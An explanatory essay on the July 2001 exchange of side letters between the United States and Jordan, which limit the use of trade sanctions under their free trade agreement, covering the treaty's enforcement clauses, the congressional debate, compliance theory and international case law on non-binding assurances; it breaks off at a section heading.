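# Non-binding side assurances that limit the enforcement of binding clauses in international agreements

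## How treaty clauses are enforced, and what the United States and Jordan wrote in 2001

A side assurance is a statement that a government makes outside the text of a treaty about how it expects to use its rights under that treaty. In some cases, two governments sign an agreement with binding clauses and then tell each other in writing that they do not expect to use the formal procedure for enforcing them. This leaves the treaty text unchanged but may make it less likely that either government will ever bring a complaint. The best documented case is an exchange of letters between the United States and Jordan in July 2001 about a free trade agreement with labour and environmental clauses. Governments could in principle write similar letters alongside agreements on the most capable AI systems, but this is so far hypothetical.

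### Binding clauses, complaints and side letters

A treaty clause is binding if breaching it breaches international law. A state in breach has to stop, and usually has to repair the harm. How much a binding clause demands depends heavily on its verb. A tribunal can judge whether a party has met a requirement that it "shall enforce" its labour laws, but a clause saying it "shall strive to" improve those laws requires only effort, and a government can nearly always point to some.

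No police force enforces treaties, and an international court can generally hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Trade agreements therefore usually contain their own procedure, called formal dispute settlement. The complaining government first requests consultations, which are talks with a deadline. If the talks fail, it can ask for a panel, typically of three people, to hear both sides and report on whether a breach occurred. If the panel finds a breach and the other government does not correct it, the complaining government may impose a remedy. This is often a trade sanction, meaning a higher tariff or some other barrier against the other country's goods, though some agreements provide for a fine first. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a similar procedure for its members. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Dispute Settlement in the World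 Trade Organization (WTO)*, a briefing for the US Congress, WTO panels are automatic, so a government cannot prevent one by objecting.

Only governments can take these steps. A trade union with evidence of a breach can bring it to a government, but that government decides whether to request consultations, as the World Bank handbook *Preferential Trade Agreement Policies for Development* makes clear. This freedom is called enforcement discretion, and it exists with or without a side letter. A side assurance about enforcement is therefore slightly odd, because it tells a treaty partner how a government expects to make a choice that the treaty already leaves to that government.

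A side letter is a letter that governments exchange alongside a treaty. Its legal force depends on its wording, not its label. Some side documents contain quite definite duties. On the day they signed their free trade agreement, the United States and Jordan also signed a memorandum on transparency in disputes. According to Tiemann's *U.S.-Jordan Free Trade Agreement* (2001), a Congressional Research Service report on the environmental provisions, the memorandum obliges both governments to seek the views of their publics once either has requested consultations, to publish their submissions to a panel, and to open the oral hearings. Bolle's *U.S.-Jordan Free Trade Agreement* (2001), the service's main report on the treaty, records that another memorandum required Jordan to raise its criminal penalties for infringing intellectual property to 6,000 dinars, about $8,500. The letters of July 2001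 are much vaguer than these memoranda.

### The environmental and labour clauses

President Bill Clinton and King Abdullah II announced the negotiations on 6 June 2000, and their governments signed the agreement on 24 October, after three main rounds of talks. Little trade was at stake. In 2001 the United States bought $229 million of goods from Jordan, about 0.02% of all US imports, and sold Jordan $339 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's report on the labour provisions, *Jordan-U.S. Free Trade Agreement* (2003). The motive was largely diplomatic. In *Statement on Congressional Action on the United States-Jordan Free Trade Agreement*, Bush (2001) listed peace and security in the region before jobs and investment among the things the agreement would promote.

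The controversy came from where the negotiators put the labour and environmental clauses. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) of the 1990s has its labour duties in a side agreement, which, unlike a side letter, is a full agreement with its own dispute procedure. The Jordan agreement was the first US trade agreement with several worker-rights provisions in its main text, where the general dispute procedure could apply to them.

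Article 5, on the environment, and Article 6, on labour, are nearly parallel, and much of the language in each is soft. The two governments recognise that it is inappropriate to encourage trade by relaxing domestic laws, and each "shall strive to ensure" that it does not waive those laws to attract trade with the other. Each also agrees to strive for high levels of environmental protection and for labour standards consistent with internationally recognised rights. In Article 6, both countries also reaffirm their obligations as members of the International Labour Organization.

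Articles 5.3(a) and 6.4(a) contain the binding duty, in wording that differs only in the kind of law covered. A party "shall not fail to effectively enforce" its laws, "through a sustained or recurring course of action or inaction", in a way that affects trade between the two countries. A complaining government therefore has to show a pattern of failures that affected US-Jordan trade and occurred after the agreement's entry into force. Even then, the other party has complied if its inaction reflects "a reasonable exercise of such discretion" over investigations and prosecutions, or a bona fide decision about how to allocate its resources. Tiemann reports that some supporters of the duty feared this left so much room that hardly any circumstances would count as a violation.

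The duty is also defined by each country's own law, so Jordan has to enforce Jordanian labour law, whatever it contains. The law has to relate directly to one of five subjects: freedom of association, collective bargaining, forced labour, the minimum working age, and acceptable conditions on wages, hours and safety. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates US trade agreements, pointed out in its *Comparison of the Labor Provisions in the U.S.-Jordan, CAFTA-DR, and Morocco FTAs* (2005) that discrimination at work is not on the list. On the American side, only federal law counts, so the agreement does not cover state and local labour laws.

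American officials have disagreed about which parts of Article 6 could be taken to a dispute panel. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2003 that all the worker rights in it were subject to dispute resolution. USTR's *CAFTA Is Stronger Than the Jordan FTA on Labor* (2005), which argued for a new agreement with Central America and the Dominican Republic (CAFTA), took the narrower view that only the duty to enforce existing law was subject to it, and attributed that view to Clinton. But the passage it quoted from Clinton is about whether either country must adopt new laws, and does not mention dispute settlement. The treaty texts favour the broader view, because CAFTA has a sentence barring dispute settlement for every labour provision except the enforcement duty, and the Jordan agreement has no such sentence. The difference may be small in practice, since a panel would struggle to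 find that a government had failed to "strive".

### Article 17 and the road to a remedy

Article 17 applies to the whole agreement. A government can invoke it over the meaning of a provision or the other side's failure to carry out an obligation. A government can also invoke it over measures that severely distort the balance of trade benefits or substantially undermine the agreement's fundamental objectives, so a complaint need not allege a breach.

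The process starts with consultations, for which the treaty allows 60 days. Article 16 requires the other government to reply promptly and consult in good faith. If the talks fail, either party may refer the dispute to the Joint Committee, a standing body under the US Trade Representative and Jordan's trade minister. The committee decides by consensus, so either government can block a decision, but after 90 days (or another period the committee agrees on) the dispute can go to a panel of three. The panel has 90 days to issue a non-binding report with its findings of fact and conclusions. The dispute then returns to the Joint Committee, which has 30 days to try again to resolve it, "taking the panel report into account". The four periods add up to 270 days.

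If the committee still has no solution, the affected party "shall be entitled to take any appropriate and commensurate measure". The panel cannot order anything, and most of the agreement's enforcement depends on this clause. The clause does not define "measure" or require the panel to have found a breach, and it lets the affected government judge, at least in the first instance, what is appropriate and commensurate. The Congressional Research Service concluded that trade sanctions appeared to be included. Malkawi, in *Contents and Features of Dispute Settlement under US Jordan FTA*, finds that the process differs from those in other US agreements with Arab countries on appeals, on the panel's report and on how the parties carry out that report.

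In a June 2005 brief, USTR claimed that the Jordan agreement "allows any party to block the formation" of a dispute panel. A month later, USTR's *CAFTA and Labor* (2005) claimed that Jordan could "simply indefinitely block" a panel on labour issues. Neither brief cites an article of the agreement to support its claim.

The steps of Article 17, as Tiemann sets them out, give neither party a veto. Either party can move a dispute out of consultations, and if the committee fails to agree, the dispute can go to a panel. The weak point is the panel's membership, because the parties choose the panel themselves and neither Tiemann nor the 2003 report mentions any outside authority that appoints a member when one government declines to. A government could probably stall the process by never naming anyone, and this may be what USTR had in mind. The treaty gives no right to do this, and it would be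 hard to reconcile with the duty to make every attempt at a settlement. It could still have serious consequences, because the final 30 days follow the panel's report. Without a panel, the complaining government would have trouble showing that it had reached the stage at which it may take measures.

USTR's own record also gives some reason for caution about the blocking claim. In its February 2005 comparison of labour provisions, USTR described the enforcement duty in the Jordan agreement as enforceable through dispute settlement. In another brief it called the Jordan clause "fully enforceable by the dispute settlement mechanism". USTR made both this statement and the blocking claim as part of its campaign for CAFTA, the first to defend CAFTA's identical clause against critics and the second to argue that CAFTA was the stronger treaty.

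### The letters of 23 July 2001

Zoellick (2001), in *Side Letter on Dispute Settlement*, wrote three paragraphs as US Trade Representative to Jordan's ambassador in Washington. On the same day the ambassador, Muasher (2001), sent Zoellick the same three paragraphs, word for word, in his own *Side Letter on Dispute Settlement*. This may not count as a reply, since neither man mentions the other's letter, asks for confirmation or describes the exchange as an agreement.

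Each letter begins, "I wish to share my Government's views on implementation of the dispute settlement provisions". Both governments call their statements "views" and refer to the dispute settlement provisions as a whole. Neither letter contains the words "labor" or "environment".

Each man then writes that, given the close relationship between the governments, the volume of trade and the clarity of the rules, he "would expect few if any differences to arise". The next sentence is the strongest in the letters and the only one about what a government will do. "Should any difference arise under the Agreement", each government "will make every effort to resolve them without recourse to formal dispute settlement procedures". "Any difference" covers disputes over tariffs or drug patents as well as factory inspections. Each government promises only effort, and nothing in the sentence rules out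 a complaint if that effort fails.

Much of that promise was already in the treaty. Under Article 16 the parties "shall make every attempt" to settle, to both sides' satisfaction, anything that could disturb the working of the agreement. The letters add the phrase about avoiding formal procedures, but they do not specify where those procedures begin. Consultations are the first step under Article 17, yet both men recommend "bilateral consultations" as a suitable way to settle differences. Formal procedures must therefore begin at a later step, most naturally the panel.

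In the third paragraph, which concerns sanctions, each government says it "would not expect or intend" to secure its rights through the dispute settlement procedures "in a manner that results in blocking trade". A government can change its expectations and intentions. The sentence also presupposes that the rights still exist, and it covers only how a government uses the procedures. A government that requested a panel solely to obtain a public finding would block no trade, so it would act consistently with the sentence, provided it had first made the effort promised in the previous paragraph. It is unclear whether a moderate tariff increase would amount to "blocking" trade.

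Finally, each government considers that "appropriate" measures for resolving differences would be consultations and other procedures, "particularly alternative mechanisms", that would help to secure compliance "without recourse to traditional trade sanctions". The word "appropriate" seems deliberate, because Article 17 entitles a party to an "appropriate and commensurate measure". According to the Congressional Research Service, which cites a trade newsletter of April 2001, some observers had proposed letters in which the two countries would agree that this phrase did not mean sanctions. Zoellick and Muasher did not go that far. Their letters neither cite Article 17 nor interpret its wording, and the word "traditional" leaves room for other, unspecified penalties. Compliance remains an explicit aim.

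Copies of the text differ by one word. Bolle, Tiemann and the 2003 report all quote the sanctions sentence with the phrase "dispute settlement enforcement procedures". The word "enforcement" is missing from the Commerce Department's posted copy of the US letter and from both of its posted copies of Muasher's letter for Jordan. The second copy of Muasher's letter carries a warning that it is for general reference and that anyone who needs a legal text should use the official archives. The postings all contain the misspelling "approprite", so they probably go back to a single typed text, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. The three reports come from one research service and may also share a source, so only the signed originals would show which wording is correct.

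Whether the sentence includes the word "enforcement" makes little difference. The word would point more clearly to the last step of Article 17, the taking of measures, but the words about blocking trade already largely indicate that step.

Later paraphrases have changed the letters' meaning more than the stray word does. In both Bolle and the 2003 report, the governments "pledged to resolve" differences without formal procedures, which drops "every effort" and turns an attempt into a guarantee. The 2003 report's conclusion describes a pledge not to use sanctions over labour violations, which is firmer on sanctions than the letters are but covers fewer subjects. USTR wrote in 2005 that the two governments had "explicitly rejected trade sanctions to resolve disputes", but the letters contain only an expectation and an intention. Tiemann's summary, that the governments stated their intent to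 try to resolve differences without formal procedures, is the closest to what Zoellick and Muasher signed.

### From signature to entry into force

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2000 | The United States and Jordan sign the agreement |
| 6 January 2001 | Clinton submits it to Congress |
| 28 March and 4 April 2001 | Members introduce the first implementing bills in the Senate and the House |
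| 9 May 2001 | Jordan's parliament approves the agreement |
| 21 June 2001 | Zoellick states that the Bush administration will not seek to alter the text |
| 17 July 2001 | The Senate Finance Committee rejects an amendment to restrict dispute settlement on labour and environmental issues |
| 23 July 2001 | Zoellick and Muasher exchange letters |
| 24 July 2001 | Representative Thomas introduces H.R. 2603, the bill that becomes law |
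| 26 July 2001 | The Senate Finance Committee and the House Ways and Means Committee approve implementing bills |
| 31 July 2001 | The House passes H.R. 2603 by voice vote |
| 24 September 2001 | The Senate passes it by voice vote |
| 28 September 2001 | President George W. Bush signs it into law |
| 17 December 2001 | The agreement enters into force |

The letters came nine months after the agreement was signed and eight days before the first vote by a full chamber of Congress. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. R. 2603* (2001), which became the U.S. Congress' *United States-Jordan Free Trade Area Implementation Act* (2001), is dated the day after the letters. Senators knew of the letters when they voted in committee, because the transcript of the Senate Finance Committee's *Executive Committee Meeting* (2001) shows several of them arguing about what the letters were worth. Senator Charles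 Grassley later said in *Grassley Statement on Senate Passage of U.S.-Jordan Free Trade Agreement* that the committee was able to finish the bill that day because of the letters. The transcript suggests another cause as well. The committee had dealt with the amendments on 17 July, but the chairman explained that it had then lacked the quorum to send the bill on.

Jordan approved the treaty before the letters existed, so the American Congress voted with an assurance that Jordan's parliament had not seen. Bolle and Tiemann date the Jordanian parliament's approval to 9 May, while the 2003 report dates the Jordanian government's approval to 15 July. These may be two separate acts, or one of the dates may be wrong, but both dates are earlier than the letters.

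In July 2026 the White House published the *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Hashemite Kingdom* (2026), a text on reciprocal trade whose stated purpose includes supplementing the rights and obligations of the 2000 treaty. Its labour article binds only Jordan, which "shall protect internationally recognized labor rights", without the word "strive" used in Article 6. Its enforcement article provides for no panel, Joint Committee or timetable. A party that considers the other in breach may act under its own law, after seeking consultations "when practicable". The agreement does not take effect until 60 days after both governments have notified each other that their internal procedures are complete. The 2001 letters concern differences under the agreement signed on 24 October 2000, and their wording does not extend to the 2026 agreement.

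## Three views of what such letters do

Members of Congress began arguing about the letters within days of the exchange. Critics thought the letters deprived the labour and environmental clauses of their force. Defenders credited them with getting the agreement through Congress and replacing threats with cooperation. Others thought they changed very little, because neither government had to bring a complaint anyway. Most speakers on every side supported free trade with Jordan, so the argument was largely about enforcement.

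### The case that the letters weakened the clauses

Representative Sander Levin of Michigan, who managed the Democrats' time in the House debate of 31 July 2001, put the critics' case most carefully. He conceded that the letters "do not amend the agreement, they do not forego any of its provisions". According to the Congressional Record (2001), he objected to a government announcing in advance that it did not expect to use sanctions, however serious the violation. He argued that sanctions are "always a last resort" and that the treaty already required a long period of consultation and mediation first. On this reasoning, the letters added little to the talks and removed the threat of sanctions if they failed. Levin called the result "a step backwards for future constructive action on trade".

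The letters cover every kind of dispute, but Representative Benjamin Cardin of Maryland argued that they hurt labour and the environment in particular. Most of the commercial duties in the agreement also bound both countries as members of the WTO, so a government could take a complaint about tariffs there, but it had nowhere else to take a complaint about labour inspections. Cardin concluded that the letters made labour and the environment "a second tier issue", and David Bonior, the Democratic whip, made the same argument.

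This is right for most of the commercial clauses, but probably not all. In the same debate, Sherrod Brown of Ohio complained that the agreement protected drug companies more strictly than WTO rules did. Where it did, drug-patent disputes could not have been taken to the WTO either, so the letters would have weakened those clauses too.

Jim McDermott of Washington was more worried about Congress. He imagined a president who submits a treaty for approval and, while members are voting, sends the other government a letter saying that he did not mean it. In 2001, members had the letters before they voted. But McDermott had identified a real way in which side assurances differ from amendments, since a president can send an assurance without asking Congress to approve it.

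In June 2005 USTR, the office that had written the American letter, was promoting CAFTA. Under CAFTA, a government that breached the labour clause could be fined up to $15 million a year and then face trade sanctions if it did not pay. USTR said that the Jordan agreement had no fines and that the United States and Jordan had "explicitly rejected trade sanctions to resolve disputes". If both statements were accurate, a breach of the Jordan labour clause would carry no economic penalty, which is close to what Levin and Bonior had feared.

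The brief is weaker evidence than it looks because it overstates what the letters say and also blames the treaty's own panel system, which was older than the letters. Even by USTR's account, the letters were only one of several reasons the agreement was hard to enforce.

Later events at most partly confirmed Levin's fear of a bad precedent. In August 2002, Congress renewed the president's authority to negotiate trade agreements and made a partner's enforcement of its own labour laws one of the principal negotiating objectives, according to the Congressional Research Service. CAFTA also had penalties for labour violations, although it capped the fines.

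### The case that the letters won approval and favoured cooperation

Bill Thomas of California, the Republican chairman of the House Ways and Means Committee, put both letters into the record and defended them, telling the House, "Frankly, we would not be here today without the letters". He objected that the Clinton administration had extended "old-fashioned trade sanctions" to labour and the environment, a structure he called unacceptable to the Bush administration and the House majority, though he didn't object to discussing those subjects in a trade agreement. The letters let the majority accept the text without reopening a signed treaty with an ally.

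Thomas also thought the letters were a better way to secure compliance. He described them as a commitment to "a cooperative structure" and hoped to build future trade legislation on them. Eric Cantor of Virginia called sanctions "controversial and potentially ineffective". David Dreier of California argued that poor countries raise their standards as they grow richer, and that sanctions hinder that growth. This may be the defenders' best argument on the merits, because a tariff imposed over conditions in a Jordanian clothing factory would threaten the jobs of the workers the clause was meant to protect.

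The copies that Thomas put into the record and those that the Senate printed in September both include the word "enforcement" in the letters' sentence on sanctions. The two printings differ in several other small details, which suggests that different people typed them. The word was therefore probably in the originals and left out of the Commerce Department's postings.

Jordan had already consented to the agreement, so the letters were not needed to secure its consent. According to Cardin, Washington had asked for them. In April 2001, a trade newsletter cited by the Congressional Research Service reported in a headline that Jordan opposed reopening the agreement but would accept a side letter. Levin recalled that King Abdullah had been willing from the start to negotiate on labour and the environment. Thomas replied that Jordan would have agreed to whatever the Clinton administration proposed,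 and that sanctions had not been Jordan's idea either. Both men may have been right, since Jordan may simply have accepted the clauses from one American administration and the letters from the next.

The consent that the letters secured was therefore American, and the evidence for this is stronger for the House than for the Senate. The House passed the bill by voice vote, under a procedure that allowed 40 minutes of debate and required a two-thirds majority. A voice vote does not record names, so nobody can count the members whom the letters persuaded. But Thomas introduced the bill and his party controlled the timetable, so his statement that it would not have reached the floor without the letters deserves some weight. His party's control of the timetable also means that the letters removed an obstacle their own supporters had created. Lloyd Doggett of Texas accused the Republicans of having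 "slow-tracked" the agreement for six or seven months.

According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress could also have amended the implementing bill, rejected the agreement, or approved it on conditions that would in effect have required renegotiation. Each of these options would have been slower or riskier than two short letters.

Senators gave different reasons for letting the agreement pass. Charles Grassley, the senior Republican on the Senate Finance Committee, told the committee on 26 July that the letters were "a very important step", though perhaps not enough for every senator. In the floor debate of 24 September (Congressional Record, 2001), he added that they had addressed his own concerns well enough for him to go ahead. Phil Gramm of Texas, who had led the opposition, said he stood aside because the United States needed Jordan's help against terrorism after the attacks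 of 11 September. He argued that the agreement would never have become law without that crisis.

Gramm's speech also poses a problem for the defenders. Two months after the exchange, he still warned that an outside panel could decide that the United States had relaxed its clean-air rules to gain a trade advantage, and that reprisals against American goods could follow. He would have worried much less about this if he had thought the letters reliably ruled out sanctions.

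The letters probably helped the agreement in both the House and the Finance Committee. The attacks cannot explain either vote, because the House voted six weeks before them and the committee voted in July, when, as Senator Max Baucus later recalled, only two members dissented. In the full Senate, the attacks seem to have mattered more than the letters to the agreement's leading opponent.

### Managing compliance or enforcing it

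Scholars of international relations had been debating a more general version of this question since the early 1990s. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments mostly intend to keep the treaties they sign, and that failures usually result from vague treaty language, a lack of money or trained officials, and the time it takes to change how a country works. Sanctions do little about any of these causes and are costly to the government that imposes them. Chayes and Chayes therefore preferred to manage compliance through reporting, reviews, technical help and persuasion.

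In reply, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that governments usually comply, but they thought this proved little because many treaties ask governments to do roughly what they would have done anyway. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it changes what a government would otherwise have done. A deeper treaty gives each party more to gain by cheating, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment to hold. On this account, a good compliance record without sanctions may only show that the treaty was shallow.

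The Jordan agreement is hard to classify by this test because the depth of the duty to enforce one's own laws depends on the gap between Jordanian law and practice, which the treaty text does not describe. The duty would be shallow if the government already enforced the laws it wrote, but fairly deep if its labour ministry had been ignoring violations in export factories, because real enforcement could then be expensive.

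Defenders of the letters can draw only partly on Chayes and Chayes. Managing compliance requires someone to collect information, review it and follow up. Zoellick and Muasher recommended "alternative mechanisms" but did not create one. Their letters assigned no one to inspect factories and set no date for a review. A government that gives up sanctions without replacing them is following neither school's advice.

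### The case that the letters changed little

Some people who think the letters hardly mattered argue on legal grounds, and others on practical grounds. Baucus, a Montana Democrat who chaired the Finance Committee, made the legal argument. He told the Senate that the letters did not change the agreement "one jot". They gave the views of the current administration and did not bind later ones, he said, and a future administration that wanted sanctions "will be free to act accordingly". This fits most of the letters' wording, though the two men who wrote them referred to "my Government", a broader term than one administration. According to the Congressional Record, Baucus had also just introduced the letters as a sign of "common agreement on a critical point", which makes them sound more important.

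In practice, sanctions were never likely. Representative Ken Bentsen of Texas made this point in a written statement in the House record. Trade with Jordan was tiny, the alliance was valuable, and he thought it "highly unlikely that any Administration, Democrat or Republican, present or future" would have to impose sanctions. Consistent with this, Anderson (2004), in *The United States Jordan Free Trade Agreement*, reports that the US International Trade Commission, an independent federal agency, had concluded that the agreement would have no measurable effect on total US exports, imports, production or employment. A government that signs an agreement mainly to support an ally has a clear reason not to punish that ally under it.

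Anderson also argues that the environmental clauses could not protect the environment because they are ambiguous and lack a binding dispute process. This criticism applies to the treaty itself, and if it is correct, the clauses had little force for the letters to remove.

*Improving Enforcement* (2008), by the advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch, contains the fullest account of enforcement discretion. Under US trade agreements, a government "may request" consultations or a panel but is never required to. An office in the US Department of Labor investigates complaints about labour rights and writes a report. It can then make a non-binding recommendation for consultations or a formal case.

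Governments have the same discretion over commercial clauses, as Human Rights Watch acknowledged, so discretion alone cannot explain why labour clauses fared so badly. The organisation also blamed governments' reluctance to strain diplomatic relations over workers' rights, and said they put strategic interests first even when the abuses were severe. A company facing a trade barrier abroad could also get help from the Commerce Department with one phone call, while a union had to prepare a detailed legal submission on its own. By 2008 no labour complaint under any US trade agreement had gone beyond talks between ministers.

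Human Rights Watch regarded governments' discretion as the problem and wanted future agreements to require them to move a complaint forward when talks failed. Its argument suggests that a formal labour case was unlikely with or without the Jordan letters, but it was not a defence of side letters.

Critics of the letters reasonably reply that a letter could make a case less likely even where one was already unlikely. A government that has written that it does not expect to use sanctions has to explain why it has changed its mind if it later brings a case, while one that kept silent does not. Officials who would rather avoid a quarrel can also cite the letter, and unions may stop filing complaints that they expect to fail. Where the chance of a case was already low, though, a letter could not reduce it by much.

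### A formula for the disagreement

A simple model shows where the three views part. Suppose that a government gains *g* by breaching a clause. Let *d* be the chance that its treaty partner detects the breach, *q* the chance that the partner then brings a formal case, and *s* the penalty if it does. Let *r* be the informal cost of getting caught, such as embarrassment, diplomatic pressure or lost orders from foreign buyers. The threat of these costs deters the breach if

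*d*(*qs* + *r*) > *g*

The left-hand side is the expected loss from the breach. The numbers below are illustrative, with *g* = 10, *d* = 0.5 and *s* = 60. Nobody has measured these quantities for Jordan.

| Situation | *q* | *r* | Expected cost | Does it deter the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No letter, and a real chance of a case | 0.4 | 5 | 14.5 | Yes |
| Letter, with weak informal pressure | 0.1 | 5 | 5.5 | No |
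| Letter, with strong informal pressure | 0.1 | 20 | 13 | Yes |
| No letter, but a case was always unlikely | 0.1 | 5 | 5.5 | No |

Levin fears a move from the top row to the one below it, where the letter cuts the chance of a case from 0.4 to 0.1. The expected cost then drops below the gain, so the breach becomes worthwhile. Thomas hopes that consultations and goodwill will make informal pressure strong enough to hold the expected cost at 13. According to the argument from discretion, the chance of a case was already 0.1 before the letter, so the letter left the expected cost unchanged at 5.5.

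With these numbers, deterrence requires *qs* + *r* to exceed 20. If informal pressure stays at 5, the chance of a case has to be above 0.25. A letter that lowered that chance from 0.4 to 0.3 would not change the outcome, because the clause would still deter. Nor would a letter that lowered it from 0.2 to 0.1, because the clause was already too weak to deter. The letter matters most when the chance of a case was only just above 0.25 without it.

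The model also shows what cooperation has to achieve. When the chance of a case falls to 0.1, informal pressure must rise from 5 to more than 14 to prevent the breach, and to 23 to restore the full expected cost of 14.5. Better monitoring could help instead by raising the chance of detection. But if informal pressure stays at 5, the partner would have to detect about 91% of breaches, which would be difficult for a government monitoring factories in another country.

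The Jordan letters are firmer about avoiding sanctions than about avoiding complaints, so they may have lowered *s* more than *q*. If the chance of a case stays at 0.4 but the other government now expects only an embarrassing panel report, worth 15, instead of a tariff worth 60, the expected cost is again 5.5.

The model assumes that the government weighs the consequences before it breaches, but a labour ministry with too few inspectors may fail to comply however large the penalty is. Chayes and Chayes had such cases in mind, and money for inspectors would do more in them than any threat. The model also treats informal pressure as independent of the formal threat, but a minister may take a quiet complaint seriously because a public one could follow. If so, a letter that lowers *q* also lowers *r*, and cooperation weakens just when the defenders need it to strengthen.

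### The cruxes

One view is that the letters have legal effect and prevent either government from bringing a claim. If so, *q* would fall to zero whoever was in office, and the critics would have understated their case. Levin and Baucus disagreed about whether the letters were harmful but agreed that the letters did not change the treaty. If they were right, the letters could work only by changing what officials expected and were willing to do, and a later administration could reverse those changes.

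Thomas's defence holds only if the alternatives to sanctions produced results. Testing it means checking what the two governments did when they received credible complaints about factories in Jordan, and whether conditions then improved. Improvement would not prove that cooperation worked, because pressure from foreign buyers or fear of a formal case could also have caused it. But if the abuses continued through years of friendly consultation, the defence would be hard to sustain.

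The absence of a formal case against Jordan does not show whether the letters caused the inaction, because both the critics' view and the argument from discretion would predict it. A comparison with similar agreements that lack such letters would be a better test. If Washington readily brought labour cases under those agreements but not against Jordan, that would suggest the letters mattered. If it almost never brought them under any agreement, discretion and diplomacy would be the likelier explanation. The comparison is imperfect, because Jordan was an unusually valued ally and might have escaped a complaint even without the letters. An internal memorandum in which an official cited the letters as a reason not to proceed would be much stronger evidence.

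## Whether a non-binding assurance can block a formal claim

If the letters of July 2001 had enough legal force, they could rule out a formal case under the Jordan agreement, whoever was in office. A government facing a complaint could argue that the letters were a binding agreement under another name, or a pair of binding promises. It could ask a panel to interpret the treaty in light of the letters. It could also argue waiver, meaning that the complaining government had given up its right to complain, or estoppel, meaning that that government could not go back on a statement the other side had relied on.

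A panel under Article 17 of the agreement would probably have to decide whether the letters block a formal claim, because in 1985 the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states. According to Human Rights Watch, no labour complaint had reached a panel by 2008, so no labour panel had considered the letters by then. The best guide to their legal effect is how courts and tribunals have treated similar documents.

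### A binding agreement under another name

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) contains the general rules on making and interpreting treaties. The United States signed it but never ratified it, though American officials accept much of it as customary law, which binds states without a signature. Under Article 13, two governments can make a treaty by exchanging letters or notes if the documents provide that the exchange will have that effect, or if other evidence shows that both governments agreed it would.

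A government can bind itself in a document that its own minister considered a political statement. In 1990 the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia signed minutes of a meeting in Doha about a territorial dispute between Qatar and Bahrain. The minutes provided for Saudi mediation until May 1991, after which the parties could take the dispute to the ICJ. Qatar did so. Bahrain objected that the minutes were only a record of talks, and its foreign minister stated that he had never meant to commit his country. In *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994), the ICJ declined to consider what either minister had intended. It held that the minutes were binding because the ministers had signed a text listing commitments that their governments had accepted.

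In May 2026 an arbitral tribunal found that a fairly casual exchange had created a binding agreement, which suggests that such exchanges can remove a treaty right. Britain had agreed by treaty to send asylum seekers to Rwanda and, in a finance agreement of June 2024, to pay into a Rwandan development fund, with £50 million due in April 2025 and another £50 million in April 2026. A new British government abandoned the scheme in July 2024 and later asked Rwanda to forgo the money. In an annex to a diplomatic note of 13 November 2024, it proposed that the sums "will not be paid" and that the finance agreement "is accordingly amended". Rwanda replied the next day that "the proposed arrangements are acceptable". In February 2025, after Britain announced measures against it over the fighting in eastern Congo, Rwanda declared the arrangement rescinded, and it later claimed the money.

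In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award* (2026), two of the three arbitrators held that the exchange had amended the finance agreement. They accepted that the two notes did not prove this on their own, because Rwanda's reply did not repeat Britain's statement that the exchange would record an understanding and take effect that day. But they found the surrounding evidence persuasive. The ministers had agreed by telephone in October on how to proceed, and Rwanda had written in its own record of the call that a text it approved "would be legally binding for both parties". Rwanda had then drafted a clause under which Britain would make no further payments. The majority also took Rwanda's attempt to rescind the arrangement as confirmation that it had existed.

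Abdel Wahab (2026), the arbitrator Rwanda had appointed, argued in *Dissenting and Separate Opinion* that the other two arbitrators had mistaken political willingness for legal consent. He thought Rwanda had expected a wider deal, including an arrangement on diplomatic visas, and would not have given up the money for nothing. He also found the reasoning about rescission circular, because the majority used the word "rescind" to show that the notes were binding and then relied on their binding force to hold that Rwanda could not rescind them.

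The Jordan letters are a weaker candidate for a binding agreement even by the majority's approach.

| | Britain and Rwanda, November 2024 | United States and Jordan, July 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| What one side would lose | Two payments of £50 million | Use of the dispute procedure in a way that blocks trade |
| Main wording | The money "will not be paid" | Each government "would not expect or intend" to do so |
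| Change to the earlier text | The finance agreement "is accordingly amended" | None mentioned |
| Acceptance | "The proposed arrangements are acceptable" | Neither letter mentions the other |
| Date of effect | Britain proposed the date of Rwanda's reply | None |

Zoellick and Muasher used the same words throughout the Jordan letters, which counts in the letters' favour. Citing the ICJ's ruling in *Bolivia v. Chile* (2018), Abdel Wahab wrote that exchanged notes should use identical language, or at least take identical positions. But he also drew from the ruling a requirement that the wording express an intention to be bound and not merely a political position, and the letters mostly fail to meet it. The two governments knew how to write duties, because they had done so in the memoranda they signed with the treaty in October 2000. An internal record like the Rwandan one, in which an American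 or Jordanian official called the text legally binding, could still change this assessment.

### Promises that bind without an agreement

A government can also bind itself through a unilateral statement. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases, Australia and New Zealand sued France over its atmospheric tests in the South Pacific. While the cases were pending in 1974, the French president and his ministers announced that these tests would end that year. The ICJ held that the statements bound France, although no state had accepted them or given anything in return, so it had nothing left to decide. The Court looked for an intention to be bound and said it would read narrowly any statement that limited a state's freedom of action.

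In 2006, the International Law Commission, a body of lawyers whom the UN General Assembly elects to clarify international law, drew ten guiding principles from this and later rulings. Under them, a declaration creates an obligation only if its terms are clear and specific. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can bind a state by virtue of their office, while other representatives can do so only if authorized, and only in the areas they are responsible for. A state may not revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily, and whether a revocation is arbitrary depends partly on how far others have relied on the declaration.

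The wording of the Jordan letters is probably a bigger problem than the authority of the men who signed them. Zoellick was the US minister responsible for trade, and Muasher signed "on Behalf of the Hashemite Kingdom of Jordan". But they reported what their governments expected and intended, whereas France announced that its tests would stop. The closest the letters come to a promise is that each government "will make every effort" to avoid formal procedures, and even if that were binding, it would not bar a complaint.

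A chamber of the ICJ added another obstacle in *Frontier Dispute* (1986), between Burkina Faso and Mali. Mali's president had said in an interview that his country would accept the findings of a mediation commission. The chamber refused to treat the remark as binding, because nothing had prevented the two states from making an ordinary agreement. In 1974 France was addressing the whole world and could hardly have signed a treaty with every state, but Zoellick and Muasher were writing to each other on the same day in the same city and could easily have signed one.

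### Reading the treaty in the light of the letters

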